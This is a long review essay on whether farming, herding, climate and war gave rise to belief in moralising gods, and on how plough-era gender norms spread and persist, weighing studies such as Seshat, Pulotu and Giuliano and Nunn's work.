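Rice villages could enforce duties between neighbours because everyone knew who had missed the transplanting, but in a town of several thousand people, cheats can find victims who don't know them. Some psychologists and anthropologists argue that farming created this problem by allowing communities to grow, and that belief in moralising gods, who reward or punish people for how they treat one another, helped to solve it.

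People in many societies have believed in non-moralising spirits, which punish a missed sacrifice or a broken taboo but take little interest in whether one human robs another. Researchers also distinguish high gods, who created or govern the whole world, from lesser sources of punishment such as ancestors, local spirits or karma. The god of Judaism, Christianity and Islam is a moralising high god. An ancestor who sends illness to thieves is moralising but not a high god, so a study that counts only high gods will miss it.

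### Strangers, sheep and drought

The best-known argument is that belief in an all-seeing god helped large groups cooperate. *Religion and Morality* describes how the psychologist Ara Norenzayan and colleagues use this argument to explain the growth of societies over the last 12,000 years. They propose that groups with this belief lost less to cheats and free riders, prospered, and so spread the belief.

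This works only if belief changes how people treat strangers. In *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality* (2016), 591 people from eight communities, including some in Vanuatu, Tanzania and Siberia, divided coins in private. People who thought their god knew more and punished more were fairer to distant strangers of the same religion. But in *Gods are watching and so what?* (2023), Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues used similar games at up to 15 sites and found that believing the god cared about morality made no reliable difference. Fear of a god who watches and punishes may therefore matter more than what the god approves of.

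Another reason for herders to want a watchful god is that a flock is easy to steal while its owner sleeps. The anthropologists Hervey Peoples and Frank Marlowe add that herders fight more often than other peoples. They think a god who enforced cooperation could help feuding groups become allies. Researchers who study honour, however, propose that herders dealt with theft by building a reputation for revenge. Herders could have relied on both, but the more a god deterred thieves, the less herders would have needed revenge.

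The third argument is about ecological risk. Where rains often fail, people who share food and water are more likely to survive, and belief in a god who punishes selfishness would encourage sharing. Some birds raise their young cooperatively more often where the climate is unpredictable, which led biologists to look for a similar pattern in humans.

These explanations for moralising gods predict different patterns. If the reason is cooperation among strangers, such gods should be most common in large societies. If it is theft, herders should have them even in small groups. If it is risk, they should be common in harsh places, however people make a living. Many herders live in harsh places, so the theft and risk explanations are hard to tell apart.

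### Which societies have high gods

Most tests use a scheme that the sociologist Guy Swanson devised in 1960. It records whether a society has a high god and, if so, whether that god is inactive, active in human affairs, or active and supportive of human morality.

In 2012 Peoples and Marlowe classified 168 of the 186 well-described societies in the standard sample by whether they had a high god and whether that god was active in human life. Godfrey (2024) quotes their figures in *Origin of Belief in a Supreme Moralizing God*. Among foraging societies, 58% had no high god and another 30% had an inactive one, which leaves 12% with a god who intervened in human life. Among agricultural societies, 73% had a high god, and 62% of those gods were active or moral, so about 45% of all agricultural societies had an active or moral high god. Herding predicted high gods much better than any other means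 of subsistence. According to a commentary from UBC, social stratification was no longer a significant predictor once Peoples and Marlowe accounted for how people got their food, which counts against the idea that these gods came with large, unequal states.

In *The ecology of religious beliefs* (2014), Botero, Gardner and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 389 societies, chosen at random from 583, and used it to predict which of the other 194 believed in a moralising high god. The full model scored 0.91 on a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one randomly chosen society that believed in such a god and one that did not, the model would rate the first as more likely to believe 91% of the time. The table shows how well each factor predicted belief on its own.

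| Factor used alone | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language family | 0.89 |
| Beliefs of nearby societies | 0.86 |
| Political complexity | 0.78 |
| Scarcity or abundance of natural resources | 0.78 |
| Herding or other animal husbandry | 0.64 |
| Agriculture | 0.50 |

A society's language family predicts belief almost as well as the full model does. Agriculture alone does not help predict it. In the combined model, keeping animals multiplies the odds of belief by about 2.7, but the margin of error runs from a slight reduction to a ninefold increase. Botero and colleagues could not include farming and animal husbandry in the same model because 82% of the societies had either both or neither.

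Botero and colleagues' result for ecological risk is a little stronger, since belief was more common where food and water were scarce. It was also more common in unpredictable climates, except in the poorest environments, where it was more common if the climate was stable. They argue that both patterns reflect hardship, because when conditions are already terrible, any change is likely to be an improvement. That is possible, but they seem to have come up with this explanation after seeing the result.

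### The spread of Islam and Christianity

Neighbouring societies may share a god because missionaries, traders or conquerors brought it, which is another case of Galton's problem. Atkinson, Latham and Watts (2014) point out in *Are Big Gods a big deal in the emergence of big groups?* that Peoples and Marlowe did not adjust for this. Most of the moralising high gods in the data are around the Mediterranean, in the northern half of Africa and in the Near East, where Christianity and Islam spread.

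In the standard sample, only eight of the societies that coders judged free of the major world religions have a moralising high god. One is the ancient Hebrews. Another, the Abkhaz of the Caucasus, had lived with Christian and Muslim influence since the sixth century. Five are in the Americas, where ethnographers learned little about what people had believed before missionaries came. That leaves the Lakher of southern Asia as a credible independent case, although missionaries had been active there too.

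The link between herding and moralising high gods has the same weakness. An earlier researcher listed nine societies that supposedly had such gods before missionaries arrived. Five of them (the Bogo, Maasai, Somali, Basseri and Rwala Bedouin) keep herds in one continuous dry region that Abrahamic religions had influenced for centuries. So the apparent effect of herding may largely reflect where Islam spread.

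In 2010, the economists Christian Brown and Anthon Eff made a better attempt to separate the two. After adjusting for closeness and shared language, they found that animal husbandry still explained 11% of the variation in these beliefs, compared with 24% for diffusion between neighbours. Atkinson and colleagues object that this adjustment misses religions that travelled long distances with traders and colonists. The theory could still be true if herders borrowed their beliefs, since they may have adopted Islam readily because a god who forbids theft suited them. Testing this would require comparing how soon herders and farmers converted after meeting the same missionaries.

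### A family tree of Pacific religions

The Ethnographic Atlas also contains some plain errors about gods. It records a moralising high god for the Chamorro of the Mariana Islands and none for the Samoans. Watts, Sheehan and colleagues (2015), in *Pulotu*, note that neither people traditionally held this belief, and that both had become Christian before the date the codes refer to.

Joseph Watts, Russell Gray and colleagues built a database of 116 Austronesian cultures, whose ancestors spread by sea from Taiwan as far as Madagascar and Easter Island. It records traditional beliefs separately from later ones. *Broad supernatural punishment but not moralizing high gods* (2015) used 96 of these cultures and a family tree of their languages. When closely related cultures differ, one of them has probably changed since they separated. The researchers estimated the changes along every branch to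 test whether cultures with moralising gods went on to develop chiefdoms and states more often than cultures without them.

Moralising high gods seem to have come after political complexity, since politically complex cultures gained such gods faster than simpler ones. Belief in a broader range of supernatural punishment, by ancestors and spirits as well as gods, tended to come before political complexity. Watts concludes in *Complex societies not driven by big gods*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, that "lots of little gods and spirits" were enough to promote cooperation.

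There is little evidence about high gods, because only six of the 96 cultures had them. Nautilus' *Which comes first big cities or big gods* reports that most of the six were in South-East Asia, where Hinduism and Islam had been present for centuries. The Ngaju of Borneo, for example, worshipped a sky god called Hatara, whose name may come from the Hindu god Batara Guru. Family trees of languages are also a poor guide to beliefs that people readily borrow. *Hunter-Gatherers and the Origins of Religion* found that, of the traits it examined, high gods and ancestor worship fitted such a tree worst.

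The Pacific study partly supports the cooperation argument, but for spirits and ancestors rather than a single great god. It provides little evidence about farming itself, because most of the peoples it covered grew crops, and none about herding, which few of them practised.

### 490 unknown values

Historical records can show more directly which came first. Seshat is a databank that divides the past into centuries and codes what historians and archaeologists know about the societies in each region. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues used it to study 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years, as LSE's *A fresh look at the origins of moralising religions* recounts. In the 12 regions they focused on, they found that societies grew more complex about five times as fast before moralising gods appeared as afterwards. Belief in such gods appeared only once a society had about a million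 people, and if that is right, it could not have helped societies reach that size.

Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues examined the computer code behind this result in *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (2021). Moralising gods were recorded as present in 299 of the 801 observations, absent in 12 and unknown in 490. The code had changed all 490 unknowns to absences, and the original paper's description of its methods did not mention this.

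An invented valley shows why it matters. Complexity runs from 0 to 1, and nobody in the valley can write before the fourth century.

| Century | Complexity | Evidence about gods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | None |
| 2 | 0.3 | None |
| 3 | 0.5 | None |
| 4 | 0.8 | A text about a god who punishes thieves |
| 5 | 0.9 | More such texts |

If "none" means that there were no moralising gods, the first one appeared in century 4. Complexity rose by 0.2 per century over the three centuries before that and by only 0.1 in the century after, so complexity seems to have come first. If people already believed in this god a century before anyone wrote about him, complexity rose by 0.15 per century before he appeared and by 0.2 per century afterwards, so belief in him seems to have helped complexity grow. If we treat the unknowns as unknown, we cannot answer the question from this valley.

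The real data were just as sensitive. When Beheim and colleagues dated the first appearance of moralising gods one century earlier in each of the 12 regions, complexity rose almost twice as fast after the gods appeared as before. They had good reason to expect some delay between a belief and the first record of it. In Hawaii, the databank's first evidence of moralising gods dates from the arrival of Europeans who could write it down.

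Conquest also distorted the result. In 400 BCE, the Deccan, in India, had a complexity score of 0.31 and a population of 20,000. By 300 BCE an empire had absorbed it, so the databank recorded the empire's gods, complexity score of 0.88 and population of 18 million for the Deccan. By 200 BCE the score was 0.31 again. In the original calculation, complexity therefore rose sharply just before the gods arrived and fell sharply just after, although the Deccan's own society may have hardly changed.

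Several of the critics, including Norenzayan, had helped develop the theory that the 2019 paper claimed to refute, and six of them worked on another historical database. These ties do not affect the coding error, which anyone can check. The critics' own estimate, that moralising gods probably emerged 600 to 1,400 years before the first record of them, deserves more caution. They excluded the unknowns, which left 299 presences and only 12 absences, so the model had very little data on societies without such gods.

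Whitehouse and colleagues defended their approach, arguing that they were looking for the earliest direct evidence of these beliefs. They retracted the paper in 2021. Salvo's *Angry Gods*, quoting the website Retraction Watch, reports that *Nature* took about 21 months to accept the critique after its authors posted it online.

### War, horses and harvests

The Seshat team then collected more detailed data and tried again. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*, a corrected and extended version of the retracted paper, reports that fixing the errors did not significantly change the main findings.

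In a companion analysis, *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2021) examined what else might have produced moralising religions. They scored religions on seven features, such as whether morality was the gods' main concern, whether punishment was certain and whether it applied to rulers. A religion with all seven scored 1, and each missing feature halved the score, so a religion with five scored 0.25, compared with 0.71 if the features were simply counted. Halving gives partly moralising religions much lower scores, which could make the change seem later and more sudden than it was, but they report similar results when they added the features instead.

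They also handled gaps in the records more carefully. If records showed that a belief was absent at one date, they assumed it had been absent earlier too, unless a conquest, migration or close contact with another culture had intervened. They repeated the analysis without these assumptions. In the 19 regions where societies grew past roughly 200,000 people, moralising religion typically followed about 300 years later. The critics estimated a longer delay than that between a belief and its first record, so it is still uncertain which came first.

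Turchin and colleagues next tested which conditions in one century predicted more moralising religion in the next. The strongest predictors were cavalry and productive farming, each with a standardised effect of 0.095, followed by military technology at 0.052 and herding at 0.031. These effects are small partly because each is measured over a single century and the model already accounts for existing beliefs. Farming mattered most at middling levels of productivity. Once the model included these factors, neither social complexity nor moralising religion predicted the other.

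Their explanation is that war favoured societies that could unite large numbers of people, and moralising religion helped to unite them. People from the steppe north of the Black Sea began fighting on horseback around 1000 BCE and threatened farming states across Eurasia. If the explanation is right, herding influenced farmers' religion partly through the armies it made possible.

The case for cavalry as a cause of belief in moralising gods is weaker than the statistics suggest. Horses and world religions often spread along the same routes, and Europeans brought both to the Americas. Turchin and colleagues adjust for distance and language, but accept that the real cause may be something else that accompanied warfare. They also note that herding predicts moralising gods in the Atlas, the standard sample and Seshat. All three datasets include the same expansions of Christianity and Islam, so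 their agreement adds less support than it appears to.

### Symbols before crops

The French archaeologist Jacques Cauvin argued that religion changed first and led people to farm. In *The Birth of the Gods and the Origins of Agriculture*, published in French in 1994, he pointed to villages in the Levant around 10,000 BCE, before anyone there had domesticated crops. People there began to make more female figurines, and at Mureybet in Syria they set the skulls and horns of wild cattle into the benches of a house. Cauvin saw these as the first signs of a goddess and a bull god. They appeared thousands of years before the plough, which Braudel blamed for the decline of goddesses.

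Cauvin thought that hunters had treated animals and spirits more or less as equals. Once people imagined gods above them, he thought, they began to see the world as a hierarchy, and themselves as beings who could act on nature and not just live from it. He also argued that hunger did not force these villagers to farm, because they had plenty of wild food.

Cauvin was right that the symbols are older than domesticated crops in this region, but his interpretation of them is much less secure. A clay figurine of a woman could represent a goddess or an ancestor, or it could be a charm or a toy. Cauvin relied heavily on Çatalhöyük, a town in Turkey with images of women and bulls, but its inhabitants were farmers who lived more than two thousand years after the symbols first appeared. It is also unclear when farming began. In 2015 Ainit Snir and colleagues reported weeds typical of tilled ground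 at Ohalo II, a camp on the Sea of Galilee that people used about 23,000 years ago. If those people were already growing cereals on a small scale, cultivation started long before the symbols that Cauvin took for gods.

### Who built Göbekli Tepe

Göbekli Tepe, a hill in south-eastern Turkey, seemed to prove Cauvin right. From about 9500 BCE, people there built round enclosures with T-shaped limestone pillars up to 5.5 metres tall. Some pillars have carved arms and belts, and many show foxes, snakes, boars and vultures. All the animal bones identified there came from wild species, mainly gazelle and wild cattle.

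Klaus Schmidt, who led the excavations at Göbekli Tepe from 1995 until his death in 2014, thought nobody had lived there. He believed that bands of hunters gathered from a wide area to build a sanctuary and hold feasts, and that the need to feed so many workers encouraged them to cultivate cereals. Geneticists had traced domesticated einkorn wheat to wild plants in the nearby Karacadağ hills, which made the idea more attractive.

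Later work has undermined the view that the site was a sanctuary where nobody lived. Lee Clare, who took over the German Archaeological Institute's research there, reported in 2020 that excavators had found houses from the same period as the early enclosures, as well as channels and cisterns for collecting rainwater. At Karahan Tepe, a similar site nearby, Necmi Karul's team has also found houses near buildings with carved pillars. The builders were probably villagers who lived on wild food for at least part of the year.

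The builders of Göbekli Tepe also ate a lot of cereals. Laura Dietrich and colleagues (2019) examined more than 7,000 grinding stones and related tools from the site and found that people had used most of the grinding tools to process cereals. Microscopic plant remains confirmed that cereals were abundant. The researchers argue that people prepared the food for seasonal feasts that rewarded work on the buildings, because the gazelle bones suggest large hunts between midsummer and autumn and nobody has found large stores. It is uncertain whether the builders gathered the grain or had begun to sow it, since people can cultivate wild cereals for centuries before the plants change.

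People built the monuments at Göbekli Tepe before they had domesticated crops or herds, which refutes the old assumption that only farmers could organise such work. But the monuments do not show that religion led to farming. Settled life may have encouraged both monuments and farming, because villagers have more reason to put up heavy buildings and to look after the plants around them. People in China and New Guinea also took up farming independently, and archaeologists know of no comparable earlier monuments there. Nothing at Göbekli Tepe shows that its builders' gods, if they had any, cared how people treated one another.

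### The heavy plough and the conquest of nature

Writing about a much later period, the American historian Lynn White argued in "The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis" (*Science*, 1967) that a new plough had changed how northern Europeans saw nature, and that western Christianity justified the result.

The older scratch plough cut a shallow groove and worked well in the light soils of the Mediterranean, where a family could pull it with two oxen. The heavy plough had a blade to cut the soil, a share to slice under it and a curved board to turn it over, so farmers could work the wet clay of the north. White thought it needed eight oxen, more than most peasants owned, so they pooled their animals and received strips of land according to what each had contributed. A family's land now depended on its share in a powerful machine rather than on its needs, and White wrote that man became "the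 exploiter of nature".

White's evidence for the change in attitude was a set of illustrated calendars. Before about AD 830, Frankish calendars showed the months as passive human figures. Later ones showed men ploughing, harvesting, felling trees and slaughtering pigs.

In this argument, Christianity helped make the change possible by teaching that God made the world for humans and by driving out belief in the spirits that protected trees and springs. It also changed, as the Latin West came to value action over contemplation more than the Greek East did. But the heavy plough could not have produced the command in Genesis to subdue the earth, which is far older and comes from a region of scratch ploughs, though it could have influenced how northern Christians read that command.

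Historians soon attacked the argument. In a 1963 review of White's earlier book on medieval technology, Rodney Hilton and Peter Sawyer had already complained that the evidence for when the heavy plough spread was poor and that White overstated how much tools shape society. The calendars are also weak evidence. A Roman mosaic from Saint-Romain-en-Gal in France shows people ploughing and doing other seasonal farm work centuries before the supposed change.

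Northern farmers did not all treat the soil as something to conquer, either. In an Old English ritual for barren fields, found in a manuscript from around the early eleventh century, a priest sings masses over pieces of turf. The farmer then greets the earth as the mother of humankind while cutting the first furrow. This is only one text, but it comes from Christians who used ploughs, and it is hard to reconcile with White's contrast.

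Other critics doubted that religion or ploughs explain environmental damage. The geographer Yi-Fu Tuan pointed out in 1968 that the Chinese had cleared vast forests despite Taoist and Buddhist respect for nature. In 1989 the historian Jeremy Cohen found that Jews and Christians up to the Reformation had seldom read the Genesis passage as permission to exploit the natural world. They were more interested in what it implied about marriage, children and God's covenant.

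Survey researchers have mostly tested White's claim about Christianity. Douglas Eckberg and Jean Blocker interviewed 300 people in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and reported in 1989 that people who believed more strongly in the Bible were less concerned about the environment. Andrew Greeley found a similar link in a national survey in 1993, but it disappeared when he accounted for political views and moral rigidity. Biblical belief may therefore be a marker of conservatism in modern America, with little direct effect on views of nature.

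Neither survey tests the effect of the plough. A better test would compare regions by soil, because the heavy plough brought its largest gains on clay. In 2016 the economists Thomas Andersen, Peter Jensen and Christian Skovsgaard used this approach and found that population and towns grew faster in Europe's clay regions after about AD 1000. Researchers could ask whether people from those regions now think differently about nature, though people in richer and more urban places might do so for other reasons. The Atlas can't be used to study the heavy plough because it records whether a society had a plough but not which kind.

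White's account is also hard to reconcile with the rice theory, in which wheat farmers became individualists because they needed their neighbours less. If northern Europeans could plough only by sharing oxen, they depended on their neighbours every year.

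## How fast norms follow a new tool, and why they outlast it

The Tswana of southern Africa adopted the ox-plough in the nineteenth century, when missionaries were living among them and writing about them. This makes the order of events easier to see than in Europe, where farmers adopted the heavy plough too long ago for anyone to have recorded what they believed before and after.

### The ox-plough among the Tswana

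Before the plough, Tswana women did most of the farming, with hoes, while men looked after the cattle. *The experiences of women within Tswana cultural history* quotes the missionary Robert Moffat, who in 1842 listed men's work as war, hunting, tending and milking cows, and preparing skins. Women had "by far the heavier task of agriculture", and they built the houses too.

Missionaries demonstrated irrigation and ploughing at their stations, and traders sold ploughs and bought grain. In the second volume of *Of Revelation and Revolution* (1997), the anthropologists Jean and John Comaroff argue that the plough then gave men a larger role in farming, because oxen pulled it and Tswana custom barred women from handling cattle. Men took over the ploughing and gained more control of the crop and the money from selling it, while women went on weeding and harvesting.

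Boserup predicted this result, but for a different reason. Among the Tswana, a rule about cattle that was older than the plough determined who would plough, whether or not women were strong enough. The case therefore supports the suspicion that gender norms helped shape how the plough changed women's work.

*'Beasts of Burden'* (Kinsman, 1983) also counts against the idea that women who do the farming have high status. It describes southern Tswana women between about 1800 and 1840 as legal minors who needed men to represent them in court and could not take part in public political debates. Daughters, sisters and wives traditionally inherited nothing. The plough may have reduced women's influence over the food supply, but it cannot have created the belief that men should speak for them.

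The missionaries confound this case because they brought both the plough and their own ideas about the sexes. According to Brighton & Hove Museums' *Making Botswana*, missionaries and colonial officials with Victorian attitudes reinforced the divide between Tswana men and women. The Comaroffs' *Cattle, Currencies, and the Politics of Commensuration on a Colonial Frontier* adds that missionaries taught people to use cash, sell goods and work for wages. A Tswana man who thought in 1900 that a wife belonged indoors could have learned this in church. The case shows that a tool can reorganise farm work within a few generations, but not that the new arrangement changed anyone's beliefs.

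### Tractors in India and tea in China

Work can change even faster. India had about 2 million tractors in 2000 and 6 million in 2011, according to Afridi and colleagues, while women's share of the farm labour force fell from 39% in 1999 to 27% in 2011. The fall could have had many causes, since farming was also losing workers to other industries, so the researchers compared areas with more and less loamy soil, as Carranza had.

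Women's farm work fell much more than men's where machines did more of the tilling. Afridi and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase in mechanised tilling reduced women's farm labour by 5%. An earlier version, *Gendering Technological Change* (Afridi, Bishnu and Mahajan, 2020), attributed a fall of more than 22% over the twelve years to mechanised tilling. The comparison is convincing only for changes during this period, because Carranza found that women in loamy districts were already doing less farm work decades earlier.

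When tractors arrived, women lost work because there was less weeding to do. A norm against women driving tractors may also have kept them from getting the new jobs. Strength cannot explain the loss, because driving a tractor takes much less strength than controlling a plough and an ox.

In China, a change in earnings affected whether daughters survived. Qian (2008), in *Missing Women and the Price of Tea in China*, studied the reforms after Mao's death, which made cash crops more profitable. Women did much of the tea picking, while orchard crops relied more on men. Qian compared children born before and after the reforms in places that grew different crops. More girls survived when women's income rose and men's stayed the same, and fewer survived when only men's income rose. Higher earnings for women also increased schooling for both boys and girls, while higher earnings for men reduced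 girls' schooling.

In an earlier working paper, Qian found that raising total income alone did not change the ratio of boys to girls. *Land Reform and Sex Selection in China* (Almond, Li and Zhang, 2018) reports that across China, the number of newborn boys for every 100 girls rose from 106 in 1978 to 120 in 2000, even though the economy grew rapidly in those years.

Tea may have improved girls' chances of survival without changing how much parents valued them. A couple who expected a daughter to earn money from tea had a financial reason to look after her. Or a mother who had always wanted her daughters to live may have gained more say in the household once she was earning. The schooling results fit this second explanation rather well, because a mother's income helped both sons and daughters.

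One way to tell whether behavior reflects an incentive or a belief is to see what happens when the incentive disappears. If parents neglected girls again as soon as tea prices fell, they had been responding to earnings. If they kept treating daughters better, especially in families that had stopped growing tea, a belief had probably changed. Neither the Indian nor the Chinese research followed people long enough to see this, so both show how quickly work and incentives can change, but not how quickly beliefs do.

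### How quickly copying fades

Once a belief has formed, parents can pass it on, but imperfect copying soon weakens it. Suppose that farming with a plough once created a difference in attitudes between two peoples, and that each generation keeps a fraction r of the difference it inherited. After n generations, the remaining fraction is

r^n

| Fraction kept per generation | After 3 generations | After 10 generations | After 32 generations |
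|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.1% | Almost nothing |
| 0.8 | 51% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 60% | 19% |

At 25 years per generation, ten generations is 250 years and 32 is 800. Even if parents passed on 80% of the difference to their children, which would be a very high rate, only about a tenth of the original difference would remain after 250 years.

Measured rates can be much lower. In *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"* (2024), Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, two of the three economists behind the plough study, examined census data on Americans with ancestors from non-English-speaking countries. Among those living with their parents, having a parent who spoke a foreign language at home raised a person's own chance of doing so by about 50 percentage points. Language is not a moral belief, and American schools and workplaces put a lot of pressure on people to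 speak English. Still, a trait that fades at this rate would be gone within a couple of centuries.

Differences between countries in women's work seem to fade differently. Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, found that if women's labour force participation was 10 percentage points higher in one country than in a similar country in 1970, it was 3.3 points higher in 2012. If the difference kept shrinking at that rate, about 7% of it would remain after a century. Yet they also found that a 10-point difference in women's share of pre-industrial farm work still went with a 2.5-point difference in women's participation in 2012, with both measured on scales from 0 to 100.

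These two figures come from different measures and sets of countries, so the comparison is rough. But the link is nearly as strong over a century or more as over 42 years, which simple copying does not seem to explain. Either something kept renewing the difference, or a lasting feature of these places, such as their geography, affected women's work in both periods.

### Parents and neighbours

The table assumes that a child who does not copy a parent's view ends up without it. In a village where nearly everyone holds that view, the child will probably learn it from someone else. The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier included learning from people other than parents in the standard economic model of cultural transmission, building on earlier work by the biologists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman.

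Imagine a population in which everyone holds either view a, that women should stay at home, or view b, that they should not. Let q be the share who hold view a. A parent with view a passes it on directly with probability τ_a. If that fails, the child copies a random adult, who holds view a with probability q. The child of a parent with view a therefore ends up with that view with probability

τ_a + (1 − τ_a) × q

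Parents with view b succeed with probability τ_b, and some of their children pick up view a from other adults. Adding the two groups of children gives the share in the next generation:

q_next = q + q(1 − q)(τ_a − τ_b)

The share of people who hold view a grows if parents with view a are better at passing on their view than parents with view b, and it changes fastest when the population is evenly divided. If 70% hold view a, with τ_a at 0.6 and τ_b at 0.4, the share in the next generation is 0.7 + (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.742, or 74.2%.

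If both kinds of parent pass on their views equally often, the share of people holding each view doesn't change. Half of all parents could fail in every generation and 70% of the population would still hold view a, because the children who ignored their parents would copy a population with the same mixture of views. A norm can therefore last for centuries even if families are poor at passing it on.

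A family that emigrates loses this support, because its children copy neighbours with other views. Comparisons of immigrants' children, like those in the plough study, may therefore be weak evidence of how long a norm lasts in the place it came from.

*The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) models parents who also choose how much effort to put into passing on their values. They care about their children but use their own values to judge what is good for them ("imperfect empathy"), so they want their children to share those values. Parents in a minority have to work harder at this than parents in a majority, whose children will probably learn the majority view anyway.

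Suppose, for simplicity, that each parent's chance of success equals the share of people who hold the other view. If 90% hold view a, τ_a is 0.1 and τ_b is 0.9, so the share falls to 82.8% in the next generation and eventually settles at 50%. This could explain why small groups such as ultra-Orthodox Jews in New York keep their traditions in a large, mixed city. But it doesn't explain near-unanimity well, such as Egyptian views on scarce jobs. Near-unanimity requires parents in the majority to have some advantage over parents in the minority, which laws, religion and marriage customs could give them.

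### Law, land and marriage

Such supports do not need to be strong. Suppose each generation keeps 80% of a gap in attitudes and the law adds s points to it:

next gap = 0.8 × current gap + s

When s is 4, the law replaces the 4 points that each generation loses, so a 20-point gap stays at 20 indefinitely. Without the law, about 2 points would be left after ten generations. If a government repealed the law, the gap would take about three generations to halve, so the belief would outlast both the law and the tool.

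Inheritance rules are one such support. Tswana women who inherited nothing remained dependent on men, which gave both sexes reason to think that a woman needed a man to provide for her. The missionaries left this rule alone, although they tried to change much else. Laws on property or voting can also preserve the assumptions of the people who wrote them, and religion can do the same by presenting a farming custom as a divine command.

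A society's industries can also reinforce a norm. Alesina and colleagues suggest that societies where few women work may specialise in industries that employ mostly men. Young women then find few jobs, and people see their absence from paid work as natural. This seems plausible, but the estimated effect of the plough changed little when the researchers adjusted for each country's mix of industries.

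Marriage may be the most effective support for the norm, because it influences even people who reject it. If most men's families want a bride who has stayed at home, parents who think their daughter should work may still keep her at home to protect her chances of marrying, as other families do. Each family that does so makes it riskier for others to let their daughters work. Women's behaviour is then a poor guide to what people believe. A norm like this could last for centuries and then collapse quickly if enough families changed at once.

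### Stable climates and respect for tradition

Giuliano and Nunn asked why some peoples keep their traditions longer than others. They argue that tradition is useful when the world changes slowly, because what worked for earlier generations will probably work again.

In their model, one of two actions suits the environment. The right action gives a payoff of β and the wrong one gives −β. Each generation has a probability Δ of a shock, after which the two actions are equally likely to be right. Traditionalists copy a random person from the previous generation, with no deduction from their payoff. Everyone else learns which action is right but has κ deducted, so their payoff is always β − κ.

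Copying works well when few people do it, because the person copied has probably checked. As more people copy, old mistakes spread, until traditionalists do no better than anyone else. The share of traditionalists settles at

x = (κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ))

or at zero if Δ is larger than κ/β. Suppose the right action earns 10 and learning costs 4. If the chance of a shock is 10% per generation, x = (4 − 1) / (4 × 0.9), so 83% of people follow tradition. If the chance is 30%, only 36% do, and at 40% nobody does.

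To test this, Giuliano and Nunn used temperatures reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores and similar evidence. They divided the years from 500 to 1900 into 70 generations of 20 years and calculated each generation's average temperature in each large square of a map grid. They measured instability as the standard deviation of these averages, which reflects whether grandparents and grandchildren lived in different climates rather than the ordinary variation between good and bad years. They then matched living people to the instability in their ancestors' historical homelands.

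Across 75 countries, people whose ancestors lived in less stable climates thought tradition was less important. A one-standard-deviation increase in instability was associated with a fall in tradition's rated importance of 0.2 on a six-point scale, or 36% of a standard deviation. Within countries, the fall was only about 5% of a standard deviation.

Old practices also faded faster where ancestral climates had varied more. With the most stable ancestral climate, a 10-point gap in women's labour force participation in 1970 would still be 6.6 points in 2012, but with the least stable it would have vanished. The pattern was similar for polygamy and marriage between cousins. Among married American daughters of immigrants, 32% had a husband of the same ancestry as their mother, and this share was 4.4 points lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in the instability of the ancestral climate.

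The country results could reflect a chance match between two geographic patterns, because climate varies more in places far from the equator and from large bodies of water. After adjustment for income, latitude and historical development, the t-statistic for the importance of tradition is about 2.6, well below the level Conley and Kelly found necessary in their simulation.

The results for individuals avoid some of that problem, but the article describing them doesn't fully match its computer code. In *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) compared the two and listed 26 discrepancies. When they corrected the ones they could, 9 of the 17 main estimates became indistinguishable from zero. Results on speaking a foreign language at home were affected most, with five of seven losing significance. In their first version, they reported that the corrected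 estimates were almost always smaller, but by July 2024 they described only "a more nuanced relationship" between climate and tradition.

Giuliano and Nunn replied that most of these were disagreements about whom to include. They concede a few points, such as having counted about 1,000 unmarried couples as married, but say that none changes their conclusions. They are right to object to some of the largest corrections. Bertoli and colleagues dropped everyone living outside a metropolitan area, which removed 65% of one sample of Native Americans. They also left out Filipinos because English is an official language in the Philippines, although Filipino families have other languages to pass on.

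As critics note, the 1930 census did not systematically ask Native Americans about their language, though Giuliano and Nunn say their findings hold without that year. They also acknowledge that some of the Native American results weaken considerably in cities alone. The theory is sensible and has some support, but the effect it predicts on individuals looks small and depends on details of the analysis. It also provides only weak support for the plough thesis, even though Vu found an effect on immigrants' children only after taking instability into account.

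### Teeth from medieval graves

Giuliano and Nunn's climate data go back to AD 500, but their records of customs come mostly from the last two centuries. In *Persistence of gender biases in Europe*, Damann, Siow and Tavits (2023) used teeth to look much further back. Malnutrition, illness or injury can leave permanent lines in tooth enamel. If many more women than men at a site have these lines, families there may have given boys more food and care.

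The researchers collected about 10,000 dental records from 139 archaeological sites, with a median date of around AD 1200. For each site they calculated

share of men with damaged enamel − share of women with damaged enamel

A site where 30% of men and 50% of women had the lines scores −0.2, which suggests that people there favoured men. The researchers matched each site to 2008 and 2017 surveys of people in the same region, using 13 questions such as whether men make better political leaders.

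People in regions that had once favoured men had less equal attitudes, even compared with people elsewhere in the same country. Going from the worst possible score, −1, to equality was associated with attitudes 20% more favourable to women, though no real population is likely to be that extreme. By the same calculation, the site that scored −0.2 would differ from an equal one by only about 4%. The dental scores did not predict opinions about the European Union or government intervention in the economy, so they are less likely to simply reflect how conservative or liberal a region is in general.

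Eight centuries is about 32 generations, long enough for imperfect copying to erase almost any difference. So if the link is real, communities must have kept renewing the norm. Damann and colleagues tested this by looking at cases where transmission had been interrupted. Teeth did not predict the attitudes of immigrants living in the same regions. The link also disappeared where the Black Death had been most severe, which they judged by the later decline in cereal pollen. In the Americas, where people of European and other descent largely replaced the original population, Native American skeletons did not predict modern attitudes.

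The result for immigrants is informative because they live under the same local laws and have the same employers as everyone else, so they should show some of the pattern if these alone kept the norm alive. But each survey included only about 600 immigrants and could easily have missed a modest effect. The Black Death comparison is also uncertain. Cereal pollen falls when survivors switch from crops to grazing, and a shortage of workers could have changed women's position directly without newcomers replacing anyone.

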